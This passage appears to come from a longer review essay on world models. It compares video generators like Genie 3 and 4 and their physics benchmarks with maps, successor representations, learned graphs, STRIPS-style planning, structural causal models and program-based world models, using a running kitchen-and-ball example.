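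The equation has no separate term for a list of objects and their properties, so that information has to come from the past frames. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) introduced a Google DeepMind model that turns a text description into a world, generated at 24 frames per second, that a user can move around in. If the user returns to a place after a minute, the model has to refer back to what it generated a minute earlier. In one demonstration, the trees beside a building stayed the same as they went in and out of view. Unlike some other methods, Genie 3 does not first build an explicit three-dimensional model of the scene, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter regard its consistency over several minutes as having emerged from training.

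Models that rely on past frames have difficulty keeping track of hidden objects. If the ball rolls into an opaque bucket, no pixel shows it, and the model can track it only by using earlier frames. Genie 3's visual memory reaches back about a minute. If the user waits longer than that before tipping the bucket over, the recent frames would look the same with or without a ball inside. Google DeepMind's announcement of the next model, *Genie 4* (October 2026), still lists drifting object permanence among the limitations. The drift gets worse in long simulations, after several complex changes made by text, and as the user moves through the scene. The announcement gives the length of continuous interaction as around a minute.

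Users can change these worlds by acting, for example by walking forward or turning, or by typing an instruction while the world is running. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call the results of such instructions "promptable world events". In Genie 3 a user can alter the weather or add an object or a character, and in Genie 4 they can also direct the camera and shape the sound. An agent inside the world has fewer options than the person typing, because many of the prompted events are ones the agent could not cause itself.

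Google DeepMind describes no setting for the mass of an object or the friction of a floor. A user can ask for a heavy ball or an icy floor, but this works only if the network has learned how those words affect motion. Some researchers are trying to add numerical controls, as the title of *Learning Explicit Physical Parameter Control and Benchmarking for Video Generation* (2026) indicates, so the lack of them may be temporary. The network would still need to learn the effects of such a control.

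It is also hard to tell which part of the system works out the consequences of a change. In Genie 4, Google's Gemini models interpret instructions and make plans in the background as the world changes. In a robotics example, Google DeepMind had Gemini write a detailed plan for a task and pass each step to Genie as a caption while Genie generated the video. If the robot does everything in the right order, that may be mostly because of Gemini's plan. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the same doubt about simpler cases, such as an apple falling in a generated video. The network may have predicted the fall from the scene, or the text may have specified it.

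The summary of a NeurIPS talk, *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, describes prompted events as a way to "model counterfactuals". In the stricter sense, a counterfactual concerns a particular past case, whereas adding a bucket to a running world changes only what happens next. If the user restarts the world with a bucket in place, the model draws new random numbers, so the ball may go somewhere else for reasons unrelated to the bucket.

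*Twin Rollouts* removes this difficulty by storing the random numbers from the original run. The second run reuses them at the same moments and changes only the bucket. Nothing has to be estimated, because the model generated the first run itself, whereas with a recording of a real kitchen, someone would have to estimate everything the camera did not capture. A difference between the two videos can therefore be attributed to the bucket, although the method can't ensure that the difference is physically correct.

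### Physics tests

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, ran an early test of whether video generators learn physical laws. They trained networks on a simulated two-dimensional world in which simple equations determined how objects moved and collided. The networks predicted new videos almost perfectly when conditions resembled the training data. Larger networks and more data helped with new combinations of familiar elements, but the networks failed when conditions were outside the training range. *Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* (2025), which used the same kind of test, explains that these cases involved balls moving much faster than any in training.

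Kang and colleagues concluded that the networks were copying the most similar training example rather than applying a general rule. When no example matched in every respect, the networks matched colour first, then size, then velocity, then shape. That order makes some sense for producing a frame that looks right, since a wrong colour affects every pixel of an object, but it is a bad order for predicting a collision, in which colour has no effect. The networks were small by today's standards, so the study is better evidence that models can fail this way than of how often current models do.

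Gao, Liu and colleagues ran a much broader test in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (October 2026). They gave eight video generators a first frame and a description for each of 40 simple experiments, collecting 1,280 videos. Software then tracked the objects and checked whether their motion obeyed the relevant law. Because nobody knows how many centimetres a generated pixel represents, the tests mostly use ratios. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees with speed v reaches a height of v²/(4g) and lands at a distance of v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The height should therefore be a quarter of the distance, whatever the speed, the strength of gravity or the scale of the picture.

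The best model, Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100 overall. Physical measurements make up most of the score, but 15 points are for visual consistency, meaning that objects persist and can be tracked. The physical measurements count only if the video is consistent enough. Every video in the free-fall task passed this check, but the models averaged 26.61. At least 12 of those points came from consistency, so the models earned on average between 14% and 17% of the points available for physical measurements. The balls could be tracked as they fell, but the distance they fell did not grow with the square of the time, as it should. In a collision between two balls of equal mass, no model scored above 26.06.

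All eight models did well on a task in which water in connected vessels should settle at the same level, scoring between 93 and 99. A single photograph of the final state shows the right answer, and the training data probably contain many like it. But no single frame shows the acceleration of a falling ball. Gao and colleagues suggest that some tasks may be easier partly because they involve relatively stable arrangements.

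All of the models scored zero on the physical part of a harder task, in which a floating piece of ice with a stone inside it melts. The water level should go down, because the stone displaces its weight in water while it floats with the ice but only its volume after it sinks. Melting ice without a stone leaves the level unchanged, so a model that imitates that more familiar case will get this one wrong.

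Small differences between models on this test don't mean much, because the software ranked pairs of videos in the same order as a human judge 51.58% of the time, while two human judges agreed with each other 56.60% of the time. The low scores are more trustworthy, because the same software gave animations that followed the laws exactly an average score of 97.53. *PVBench* (2026), which measured the motion of individual objects in videos from six generators, also found weaknesses in mechanics and conservation laws. Some of the models with the best-looking videos ranked lower on physics.

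*A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests longer chains of events than single experiments do. The researchers used a simulator to build 50 scenes in which one event sets off the next, as in a row of dominoes. Nine openly available models continued each scene from its first frame and a description. The score is the area where motion occurred in both the generated video and the simulation, divided by the area where it occurred in either, so a perfect match scores 1. The models averaged 0.194, and 0.043 when the motion also had to happen at the right time.

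Li and colleagues then put the whole chain of events into the description. The score for showing the right events rose from 0.193 to 0.325, but the score for motion in the right place at the right time rose only from 0.043 to 0.067. Predicting the events was therefore only part of the difficulty. The motion scores exaggerate the failure somewhat, because a single frame doesn't determine every detail, and a tiny difference in how one domino falls can change everything after it. But this can't explain most of the errors, because in a sample of 90 videos, 84.4% of the first mistakes were basic ones, such as an object changing or an event not occurring.

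None of the October tests included Genie 4, so its scores on them are unknown. Science and Technology Daily's *世界模型* (2026), a December report on the world-model industry, notes that the field has no generally accepted test of physical understanding comparable to the standard tests for language models. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that video generators capture regularities that accompany physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws. The tests support this, since the models have learned well that a ball falls but not exactly how fast.

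### The four test changes

**Take another action.** Unlike a still picture, an interactive video model takes an action as input. Such models are meant for changes like pushing the ball instead of leaving it alone. In *What-If World*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether different actions have the right effects. They took 319 situations from real recordings of driving and robot arms, and wrote two descriptions of each that differed in one physical detail. In one pair, a van drives beside the car, and the car then either accelerates or brakes hard. The descriptions leave out which vehicle ends up in front.

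None of the nine models scored above 52% on these pairs, and the four open-source models scored about 28%. Scores were comparatively high, at 40.4%, for changes in how hard or how far something moves. In many pairs, both videos were convincing but did not differ in the right way. For example, a model might produce almost the same footage for gentle and hard braking. Each video would pass a test of realism, but a planner could not use them to decide how hard to brake.

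**Move or remove an object.** Someone can erase the bucket from the first frame, fill in the floor behind it and run the model again. This edit is workable, and the model then has to generate motion that fits it. Li and colleagues tested nine models on 150 such edits, each deleting, moving or resizing one object. They measured whether the motion that should change did, and whether the rest stayed the same. The models scored low on the first measure. Some pairs of videos were nearly identical even though removing the object should have made a large difference.

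The best scores for leaving everything else alone were only about 0.25 to 0.30. Removing the bucket disturbed unrelated parts of the scene in some videos, but much of the shortfall may come from general inaccuracy, since the best model scored only 0.312 for putting motion in the right place even when nothing was changed. In the kitchen example, that inaccuracy would still leave a user unable to tell whether the ball reached the hall because the bucket was gone.

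**Change a rule.** A still picture contains no rule to change, and the user of a video model has to rely on a description such as "the floor is icy". Changes in surface friction scored 14.2% in the test by Cai and colleagues, far below changes in force. They think the models respond to changes that have dramatic visible effects, however difficult the physics is. A language model judged the videos and may have missed subtle differences, although the researchers checked its judgements against people's.

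Mass is a purer case, because two balls can look the same but differ in weight. Li and colleagues made 75 changes of this kind, altering only the description and keeping the first frame the same. The models again responded weakly. A model can pass some tests of mass while ignoring mass altogether. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, for example, a heavy pendulum should swing at the same rate as a light one of equal length.

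Removing friction entirely is harder still, because there is no footage of a frictionless floor, though footage of ice may be close enough for a model to imitate. If current models still copy the nearest example, as those of Kang and colleagues did, they would have little to copy for a room with twice the normal gravity. Changing how a world looks is much easier. One of Google DeepMind's example prompts for Genie 4 describes a landscape made entirely of stained glass, including a flowing river, which can look like glass and still move like water.

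**State an absence or a generality.** Users of video models express absences in words. Another prompt for Genie 4 specifies exactly two axolotls, a kind of salamander, and no aquarium. The resulting frames may well match it, but the restriction is in the text, and a frame without an aquarium looks the same whether or not the user asked to leave one out. If a user types that there is no ball in this bucket and that every ball in the house is in some bucket, the model still has to show one particular house. If it shows the missing ball in a blue bucket upstairs, the user learns one place where the ball could be. Generating a thousand more houses would give more examples, but the conclusion that the ball must be in another bucket follows from the user's two statements alone.

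## Maps

A floor plan of the house can show where the bucket is without giving the bucket a colour. Whoever draws the plan can mark the bucket with a circle, a letter or a small sketch, and explain the choice in a legend. But the marker's position has to match the bucket's, because distances on the plan stand for distances in the house. Greenberg's *Map Semantics and the Geography of Meaning* treats maps as a special kind of picture that projects the ground from above and uses largely arbitrary symbols for the things on it.

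Markers also divide the scene into objects, so a program can move the bucket by changing only the position of one marker, without the guesswork that a photograph requires.

### Moving a marker

Suppose the plan shows twelve objects, which have 66 distances between them. Moving the bucket's marker changes its distances to the other 11 objects all at once. Camp (2018) points out in *Why Maps are Not Propositional* that nobody could draw a map on which the marker had moved but its distances had not changed. Someone who had written the 66 distances as sentences would have to correct 11 of them separately, and could easily miss one.

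Camp uses this to argue against treating a map as a list that pairs each symbol with a location, since a user of the list has to infer the distances. The contrast is less sharp for a computer, because a program that stores coordinates, like the robot that measures positions from the walls, only has to change the bucket's entries. A map avoids partial updates because it stores each location only once, and a table can do that too. Camp allows that computers and brains can contain maps, provided that changing one element automatically changes the relations it represents.

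Changing a map updates only the relations that its layout represents. In an example from Greenberg, a hiker at point B sees on the map that A is nearer than C. But a steep slope separates A from B, so the walk to A is longer than the walk to C. The map shows horizontal distances, but it doesn't show heights unless it has contour lines. A typical subway map preserves the order of the stations and the connections between lines, but not the distances between stations.

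### No key in any room

Suppose someone has searched a five-room house and wants to record that there is no key in any room. A sentence can do this with the negation "no" and the quantifier "any", a word that generalises over the rooms without naming them. The simplest map of the same fact is a floor plan without key markers, but this is ambiguous because it could also mean that the map doesn't record keys.

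Michael Rescorla argued in 2009 that leaving a marker off a map normally represents an absence. If a map shows mountains in grey, an area without grey is represented as having no mountains. Sentences do not work this way, since "there is a key in the kitchen" leaves open whether there is another in the hall. He concluded that placing a marker on a map is not predication, in which a sentence applies a predicate like "contains a key" to a named thing. He also holds that maps lack quantifiers. On this view, the plan could represent all five rooms as having no key without containing a symbol for "no" or "any".

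Rescorla took the details from a theory by the philosophers Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi, in which a colour on a map represents a property as present wherever the colour appears and absent everywhere else. Blumson, in *Mental Maps*, notes that a blank map is trivially true under these rules, because it has no colours for them to apply to. Oddly, then, if the plan shows a single key, in the garden shed, it represents every room as having no key, but if it shows no keys, it represents nothing about keys. The philosopher John Kulvicki avoids this by giving unmarked places the value "none of these features". The legend must then list keys among the features the map covers.

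Blumson thinks absence is not part of what a map literally represents. On his view, a house plan with no key markers would be true even if every room contained a key, and readers infer that there are no keys because a cooperative mapmaker would have marked them. Rescorla had objected that this inference could not distinguish a plan with a blank attic from a plan with the attic cut off, since both would be true in the same circumstances. Blumson replies that readers can expect the first mapmaker to mark a key in the attic, because the plan includes the attic, but not the second. Camp adds that the intuition that unmarked things are absent is strong for published navigation maps and much weaker for informal ones. If a sketch of the route to a party shows a petrol station before a turn, people don't conclude that there are no others on the way.

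A robot's designer has to decide what an empty cell means. One solution is to give each room one of three values: key, no key, or not yet searched. The first two explicitly record the result of a search, so the robot does not have to guess what a cooperative mapmaker would have done.

Camp had already argued for explicit symbols of this kind in *Thinking with maps* (2007). Aguilera's *Heterogeneous inference with maps* describes Camp as claiming that mapmakers can extend maps to represent negation, disjunction, conditionals and quantification. To record the search, the mapmaker can draw a crossed-out key in each room. If the key is in either the kitchen or the hall, the mapmaker can show this on one map by drawing a striped key in both rooms, whereas a picture would need two drawings. If two keys are missing, each needs its own pattern so that the reader can tell which possibilities belong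 together.

General claims are harder to add to a map. A mapmaker can show that five rooms have no key by drawing a crossed-out key in each. If someone then discovers a sixth room, the sentence "there is no key in any room" applies to it, but the five markers do not. Camp's 2018 article accepts a similar limit. To represent that everyone in a red shirt is carrying a gun, a mapmaker has to place the people in red shirts at particular locations, so the map always contains more than the general claim. Maps can therefore generalise over the places they show, but not over rooms or people whose number and location nobody knows.

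Blumson mainly argues that maps and language have the same kind of structure. Both are compositional, meaning that what the whole represents depends on what its parts represent and how they are arranged. Both are also at least partly recursive, because a reader can apply a rule again to its own result. On a hiking map, each contour line is a fixed interval above or below the one next to it, so a reader who knows one height can work out any number of others. Blumson accepts that ordinary maps lack negation and disjunction but considers this an accident. In the philosopher Charles Peirce's system of diagrams, writing two statements side by side asserts both, and drawing a circle around a statement denies it. Those two operations are enough to build "or" and "if".

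Five circled statements would record the search of five known rooms. Peirce's full system also has lines that stand for "something", so a circle around "something is a key and is in a room" also covers the sixth room. A Venn diagram can do the same with one circle for keys, another for things in rooms, and shading to show that the overlap is empty. Aguilera explains that Venn diagrams can express generality because their regions represent sets, whereas the regions of a map represent physical space.

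Peirce's diagrams and Venn diagrams gain generality by not representing spatial layout. Moving the word "key" to the left in Peirce's diagram does not represent moving a key, and a point in a Venn diagram does not show how far a key is from the door. Blumson wants to explain how people can understand an unlimited number of new representations, and shared structure may be enough for that. It is not enough for simulating an intervention, because there it matters that distances update automatically, and in Peirce's diagrams they don't.

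*Cognitive maps and the language of thought*, also by Rescorla, describes robots that navigate rationally using maps with geometric rather than logical structure. Such a robot assigns probabilities to several maps and updates the probabilities as it gathers evidence. If the key could be in the kitchen or the hall, the robot can keep one map for each case and assign each a probability of 50%. However, if it stored every combination separately, it would need 1,024 maps for ten objects with two possible places each.

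### Cognitive maps in animals

The psychologist Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 that rats learn a map of their surroundings as well as a set of responses. In one experiment, rats learned a roundabout route to food. The experimenters then blocked the route and gave the rats a choice of 18 paths pointing in different directions. About 36% took the path that led most nearly straight to where the food had been, compared with the under 6% expected by chance. This evidence is weaker because there was a lamp near the food, and some of the rats may have headed for the light.

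An earlier experiment by Tolman and Charles Honzik bears more directly on format. In 1930 they let rats wander for ten days through a maze with no food in it. Once food appeared at the end, the rats soon made as few errors as rats that had always found food there, so they had learned the layout before they were rewarded for using it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

In the other experiment, rats knew a short, a medium and a long path to food. The short and medium paths joined before reaching the food. When the experimenters blocked the stretch they shared, rats that ran into the block on the short path tended to go back and take the long one. They had not tried the medium path since the block appeared, but a map would show that it led to the same obstacle.

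Neuroscientists later found cells that could support such maps, including place cells and grid cells. May-Britt Moser, Edvard Moser and colleagues reported grid cells in 2005, in a region next to the hippocampus. A grid cell fires at many spots, which form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Many researchers think grid cells help an animal track distance and direction in any environment, while place cells represent particular locations.

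### A map of expected visits

An animal or robot could store which places are next to each other, or it could store where it usually ends up. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, does the second. It is a table M with a row and a column for each place. Each entry gives the number of visits an agent can expect to make to the column's place after starting from the row's place, with later visits counting for less. *Reward Bases* derives the table from a sum over future steps:

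M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

T contains the probability of going from each place to each other place in one step, given how the agent usually behaves. The discount γ is between 0 and 1, and a visit after t steps counts as γ^t. The identity matrix I counts the agent's current place.

Suppose a one-way corridor has four rooms, A, B, C and D, the agent always walks forward, and its journey ends after one visit to D. With γ = 0.5, an agent starting in A counts one visit to A, half a visit to B, a quarter to C and an eighth to D. To find the value of a room, which is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there, a program multiplies each entry in the room's row by the reward in that column and adds up the results. With a reward of 8 in D and none elsewhere, the table is:

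| Starting room | A | B | C | D | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

If someone doubles the reward to 16, the value of A becomes 0.125 × 16 = 2 at once. The agent does not have to walk the corridor again or imagine doing so.

If someone locks the door from B to C instead, the agent can no longer reach D from A, so A should be worth 0. But the stored row still contains 0.125 for D, which gives A a value of 1. Locking the door changes one entry in T but four in M, those from A and B to C and D. In a corridor of 100 rooms with the locked door in the middle, it would change 2,500 entries in M.

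The agent can correct M through experience, but slowly, because the usual learning method updates the row for a room only when the agent leaves that room. If someone carries the agent to B and it finds the door locked, it can correct the row for B, but the row for A stays wrong until the agent walks from A again.

M also depends on the agent's habits. If the agent never opens a cupboard off room B, the entry for that cupboard is 0, so putting a reward of 100 inside would not change the value of A.

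*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes the successor representation as a store of precomputed answers, which makes some questions quick to answer and leaves others without accurate answers. A graph of single steps instead stores only T or the outcome of each action, so a program has to work out answers by searching. After the door is locked, the program deletes one connection, searches forward from A and finds no way to D. However, searching can take much more computation. With 1,000 places and four actions, a standard method takes about four million steps for each pass over the graph and may need many passes, while finding the value of one place with M takes 1,000 multiplications.

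A program that has the exact table M and knows γ can recover the single steps, because T = (I − M⁻¹)/γ. M and T are therefore informationally equivalent in Larkin and Simon's sense, and differ only in format. Carvalho and colleagues write that the successor representation discards information about individual transitions, which is true in the sense that no entry in M stands for the door between B and C. To lock that door, the program could recover T, edit it and compute M again. For 1,000 places, each conversion takes on the order of a billion operations, which defeats the purpose of storing M. Neither table contains the doors that the agent never uses.

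*Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* calls the successor representation a world model, and it meets the definition used here because an agent can plan with it. The successor representation also fits some recordings from rats. A cell that represented expected visits to C would fire weakly in A, more in B and most in C, then stop in D. Mayank Mehta and colleagues found in 1997 that place cells come to behave somewhat like this when rats repeatedly run the same way along a track, because the region where each cell fires spreads backwards.

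Latent learning is also consistent with this account, because an agent can learn M before there is any reward, and *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models it this way. The detour is harder to explain. A rat that ran into the block on the short path could have corrected its predictions for that path, but its stored predictions for the medium path would still have included food. Choosing the long path suggests that the rat also knew how the individual stretches connected.

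### Revaluation in people

In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested how people store predictions by changing either a reward or a connection. In their first experiment, 58 people each played 20 games. In every game they learned two sequences of three pictures, one of which ended in a larger reward. They then saw only the second and third pictures. In some games the rewards at the two ends had switched places, and in others the connections had switched, so that each second picture now led to the other sequence's third picture.

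Both changes reversed which first picture was better. Participants then said which first picture they preferred, without having seen either since the change. Someone who had stored single steps should adjust equally well to both changes. Someone who had stored a successor representation should adjust to the new rewards but not to the new connections, and someone who had stored only a value for each picture should adjust to neither.

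People adjusted to both changes, but more to new rewards than to new connections (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). But they adjusted far more to new connections than they did in control games where nothing changed (t(57) = 9.05), which a pure successor representation cannot explain. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine stored long-run predictions with step-by-step search. People also took longer to answer when the connections had changed, which fits this conclusion because search takes time.

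A simpler explanation is that people learn new connections less easily than new rewards. The second experiment, in which 88 people moved a figure through the rooms of a castle, tested this with a condition that put a large new reward in a room participants had not been choosing. Only a reward changed, but this changed the best route later in the castle, so a stored count of visits would be wrong, as with the cupboard. Compared with the control condition, the odds that participants switched their first choice were about 22 times higher after an ordinary change of reward, 12 times higher after this change of route and 10 times higher after a change of connections. The last two did not differ significantly, which counts against the simpler explanation.

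A later study weakens that argument. In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, 130 low-risk drinkers adjusted to the change of route about as well as to an ordinary change of reward, and much better than to a change of connections. None of the models the researchers chose in advance explained this pattern. They then simulated others, including an agent that searches step by step but learns new connections more slowly than new rewards. So changed connections do seem harder for people than changed rewards, but a stored successor representation is only one possible reason.

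### Learned graphs

To build a graph of single steps, a robot has to work out which room it is in, because its cameras do not label the rooms. The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine, a neural network that James Whittington and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns to track its position by predicting its next observation. It updates a position code from its own movements and separately stores what it observed at each position. Taking one step north, one east, one south and one west returns the position code to its starting value, so the network can predict what it will observe after the fourth step even if it has never taken that step before.

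The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine learns how movements combine by exploring many worlds that share a layout but contain different objects. In a new world with the same layout, it only has to learn where each object is. Some of its units developed patterns like those of grid cells, and others like those of place cells. The same design also works on family trees, where the "movements" are relations such as parent or sibling. Whittington and colleagues designed it to predict observations, so a robot would need another component to choose routes.

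Clone-structured graphs, from Dileep George and colleagues (2021), are designed to distinguish places that look alike, such as two white-tiled bathrooms that may produce the same image. The model gives each image several hidden copies, called clones, and learns from sequences of images and actions which clone leads to which. The bathroom off the hall and the bathroom off the bedroom become separate nodes in the graph because different rooms come before and after them. A planner can delete the connection for a locked door and search for another route. But a learned graph may contain connections that do not exist in the real place, as researchers found with a network trained on taxi routes in Manhattan, and a search will use those as readily as the real ones.

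### The four test changes

**Taking another action.** A floor plan shows that the bucket is between the ball and the doorway, but not that a push will make the ball roll or that the bucket will stop it. A graph can include these effects if its nodes represent arrangements of the whole kitchen and its connections represent actions, but it grows quickly. With 100 possible positions each for the ball and the bucket, it needs 10,000 nodes, and more if it includes the ball's speed. A successor representation covers only the agent's usual behaviour, so if the child never pushes the ball, the representation contains no information about where a push would lead.

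**Move or remove an object.** Floor plans handle this change best. Deleting the bucket's marker leaves everything else in place, and a route planner that uses the plan will treat the doorway as clear. Moving the bucket with the ball underneath works less well, because the ball has its own marker, which stays behind. One remedy is a nested map, like the computer maps Camp describes, in which a building's icon opens into a map of its interior. If the bucket's icon contains the ball's marker, the two move together without a separate rule that containers carry their contents.

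In a learned graph, a bucket blocking the way between the kitchen and the hall may appear only as a missing connection between them. The graph does not record why the connection is missing, so a program instructed to remove the bucket could not determine which connection to restore. With a successor representation, the program would also have to recompute the expected visits for every starting place from which the agent could now pass between the two rooms.

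**Change a rule.** Shading the kitchen floor on a map to mark it as frictionless doesn't change the ball's predicted path unless a separate dynamics model uses the shading. In a graph of arrangements, friction isn't stored in any one place. It affects where every push leads, so someone would have to correct thousands of connections and use another model to work out the corrections. Changing the agent's rewards is much easier because a graph or a successor representation stores them separately from places. This is why doubling the reward in D took a single multiplication.

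**Stating an absence or a generality.** Suppose the mapmaker knows where all three buckets in the house are. A crossed-out ball in the first bucket shows that no ball is there. If there is only one ball, striped markers in the other two buckets show that it is in one of them, and a reader can see both possibilities at once. If the mapmaker doesn't know how many buckets or balls there are, they don't know how many markers to draw or where to put them, so "Every ball in the house is in some bucket" has to be written as a sentence in the legend.

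## Symbols, programs and causal equations

On a map, "every ball in the house is in some bucket" has to go in the legend. In logic it is an ordinary statement:

∀b (Ball(b) → ∃k (Bucket(k) ∧ In(b, k)))

The logical formula ∀b (Ball(b) → ∃k (Bucket(k) ∧ In(b, k))) means that every ball is in a bucket. It consists of separate symbols, which keep their meanings when they appear in other formulas. Replacing Ball with Key gives a claim about keys, and putting a negation sign in front denies the whole claim. The quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is") cover balls and buckets that nobody has counted. Given the further fact that a certain ball is not in the first bucket, a theorem prover, which is a program that derives consequences from logical statements, can conclude that the ball is in another one.

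Planning languages, causal equations and computer programs also let someone replace one rule of a world model and keep the rest, because their parts are separate.

### Actions as lists of changes

Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a planning program for a robot whose world model is a set of logical statements. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, a list of statements to delete and a list of statements to add. Everything else stays as it was, which is how STRIPS avoids the frame problem. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for a planning competition, describes actions in much the same way. An action for the kitchen might look like this:

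| Part | Push ball b from room r into room s |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | b is in r; the robot is in r; the doorway between r and s is clear |
| Delete | b is in r |
| Add | b is in s |

Because b, r and s are variables, one description covers every ball and every pair of connected rooms.

Suppose the goal is to get the ball into the hall while the bucket is in the doorway. The precondition that the doorway is clear fails, so the planner searches for an action that would make it true. It returns a plan to move the bucket aside and then push the ball. Now suppose the family buys balls that bounce over buckets. If someone deletes the doorway precondition, the planner returns a plan only to push the ball. This change applies to every doorway in the house and doesn't require editing the description of moving a bucket.

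The original description does not predict what happens if a child pushes an ordinary ball at the bucket. In STRIPS, an action whose preconditions fail is unavailable, so the model gives no outcome, whereas a real ball would roll up to the bucket and stop. In 1987 Edwin Pednault proposed a language in which an action's effects can depend on conditions, and PDDL also allows this. A designer can then write that the ball ends up in the hall if the doorway is clear and beside the bucket if it is not, but the designer has to think of the second case.

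Nilsson and Fikes also had to deal with facts that follow from other facts. A program can derive that two boxes are next to each other and store this as a new statement, which becomes false when the robot pushes one box away. They stored each derived statement with the basic statements it depends on, so that deleting any of those also deletes the derived statement. A map does not need to track these dependencies because it stores only the positions of the boxes.

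Unlike a picture, a STRIPS action can leave details open. If the robot goes from a to x and x is unspecified, the result describes a family of situations, one for each place the robot might be. The planner can work with the whole family and choose a destination later.

### Causal equations

Planning languages describe what an agent can do, while a structural causal model describes how quantities depend on one another. Each variable has an equation that gives its value from other variables and from background factors that the model does not explain. The right side of each equation determines the left, but not the reverse. Once the background factors have values, the equations determine the values of all the other variables.

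Suppose three variables describe an evening in the kitchen, all in minutes relative to an average day:

Z = U (how dirty the floor is, measured by the mopping it needs)

X = Z (how long a parent mops)

Y = X + 2Z + V (how late dinner is)

The background factor U covers things like muddy shoes, and V covers other causes of delay, such as a late train. U and V are independent, and each has a mean of 0. A dirty floor delays dinner through the mopping and in other ways, since the rest of the kitchen probably needs cleaning too.

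**Seeing.** Someone learns that the parent mopped for one minute longer than usual, so X = 1. Because X = Z, the floor must have been dirtier than usual, with Z = 1. The observation gives no information about V, so the best prediction is Y = 1 + 2 × 1 + 0 = 3.

**Setting** X means making the parent mop for an extra minute, however dirty the floor is. This replaces the equation X = Z with X = 1 and leaves the other two equations unchanged. The extra mopping is no longer evidence of dirt, so the expected value of Z is still 0 and the predicted value of Y is 1 + 2 × 0 + 0 = 1.

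**Imagining otherwise.** One evening, the parent mopped for the usual time and dinner was four minutes late, so X = 0 and Y = 4. How late would it have been if the parent had mopped for an extra minute? Judea Pearl, who did much to develop these models, calls the three steps of the answer abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the background factors. X = 0 means that Z = 0 and U = 0, and then 4 = 0 + 0 + V gives V = 4.
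2. Replace X = Z with X = 1.
3. Recompute with the same U and V. Z is still 0, so Y = 1 + 0 + 4 = 5.

The answer is 5 instead of 1 because the train was late that evening and would still have been late with more mopping. *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2017) shows that such questions have direct solutions in linear models like this one, which only add and multiply by fixed numbers. Here, we add the effect of the extra minute to the observed delay, which gives 4 + 1 = 5.

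According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, a causal model determines the effects of interventions and also the truth or probability of counterfactuals. The second requires more information, such as whether a changed run of a game would have the same die roll, to take an example from *What is a counterfactual?*

Experiments may not supply the information needed to answer a counterfactual question. In one model, Y equals a fair coin toss V (0 or 1), and X has no effect. In another, Y equals V when X = 0 and the opposite of V when X = 1. In both models, Y is 1 half the time whether someone sets X to 0 or to 1, so no experiment that sets X and records Y can distinguish them. But if someone observes X = 0 and Y = 1 and asks what Y would have been with X = 1, the first model gives Y = 1 and the second gives Y = 0.

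An intervention changes only what comes after it in the chain of equations. The lecture slides *Counterfactuals* use a student called Joe, with X for encouragement, H for homework and Y for exam result:

H = 0.5X + U₁ and Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U₂

Joe had X = 0.5, H = 1 and Y = 1.5, so both background factors were 0.75. Doubling his homework to 2 would have given Y = 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.90, with his encouragement unchanged. Changing the rule so that homework counts twice as much, by replacing 0.4 with 0.8, would also give Joe 1.90. But for a student who did no homework, setting H to 2 would raise the result by 0.8, while the new rule would make no difference.

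### Programs as world models

The kitchen equations have exactly three variables, but a program can loop over a list of balls of any length. A probabilistic program can also make random choices and infer which choices best explain an observation. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) proposed using language models to translate English into such programs. A general claim becomes a definition, an observation becomes a condition that the program's random choices must satisfy, and a question becomes a query. The paper was more a proposal than a test, and illustrated the approach with small examples about tug-of-war matches, family trees, objects on a table and other people's plans.

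Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, tested a system that infers the rules of ten simple video games. Each candidate program specifies what kind of thing each coloured object is, what happens when two objects touch, and what wins or loses the game. With five kinds of object there are more than 10²⁰ possible programs, so the system keeps 20 candidates and repeatedly alters exactly one rule in a candidate. For example, it might change "yellow is harmless" to "yellow kills the player". To judge a candidate, it replays the player's recorded moves in that candidate and counts how often the observed events occur. Candidates with fewer rules get a head start, and the system accepts a changed candidate T′ in place of T with this probability:

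min(1, P(T′ | evidence) / P(T | evidence))

An improvement always replaces the old candidate, and a worse one sometimes does, which helps the system to escape from dead ends.

With ten lives per game, the system solved all ten games and the median human player solved nine. A deep reinforcement learning network solved no levels. The language model LLaMA-3.1-70B, playing directly, completed no levels in seven games and at most the first of four levels in the others. Advice from earlier human players reduced the median number of attempts the system needed from 2.5 to 1.25.

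These results show that a system needs little experience when it can revise one rule at a time. But Colas and colleagues supplied that experience as symbols instead of images, and the system wrote its rules in the same language the games were written in, so it only had to find the right combination of known elements.

In WorldCoder (2024), a language model writes the world model in Python instead of the special game language, and revises it when its predictions don't match what happened. PoE-World (2025) combines the predictions of many small programs. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Schema* that earlier systems of this kind typically learn only how things change and are given a description of the objects.

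*Code World Model* (2026) describes a neural network that Meta's researchers trained on records of running Python programs, so that it learned to simulate their execution. Despite the network's name, the program is what it models, and the model itself consists of learned weights. If someone changes a line of the program, the network predicts the result and may get it wrong, whereas WorldCoder's world model is a program that the computer runs. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) makes the same distinction between a language model that predicts each change and code that computes it.

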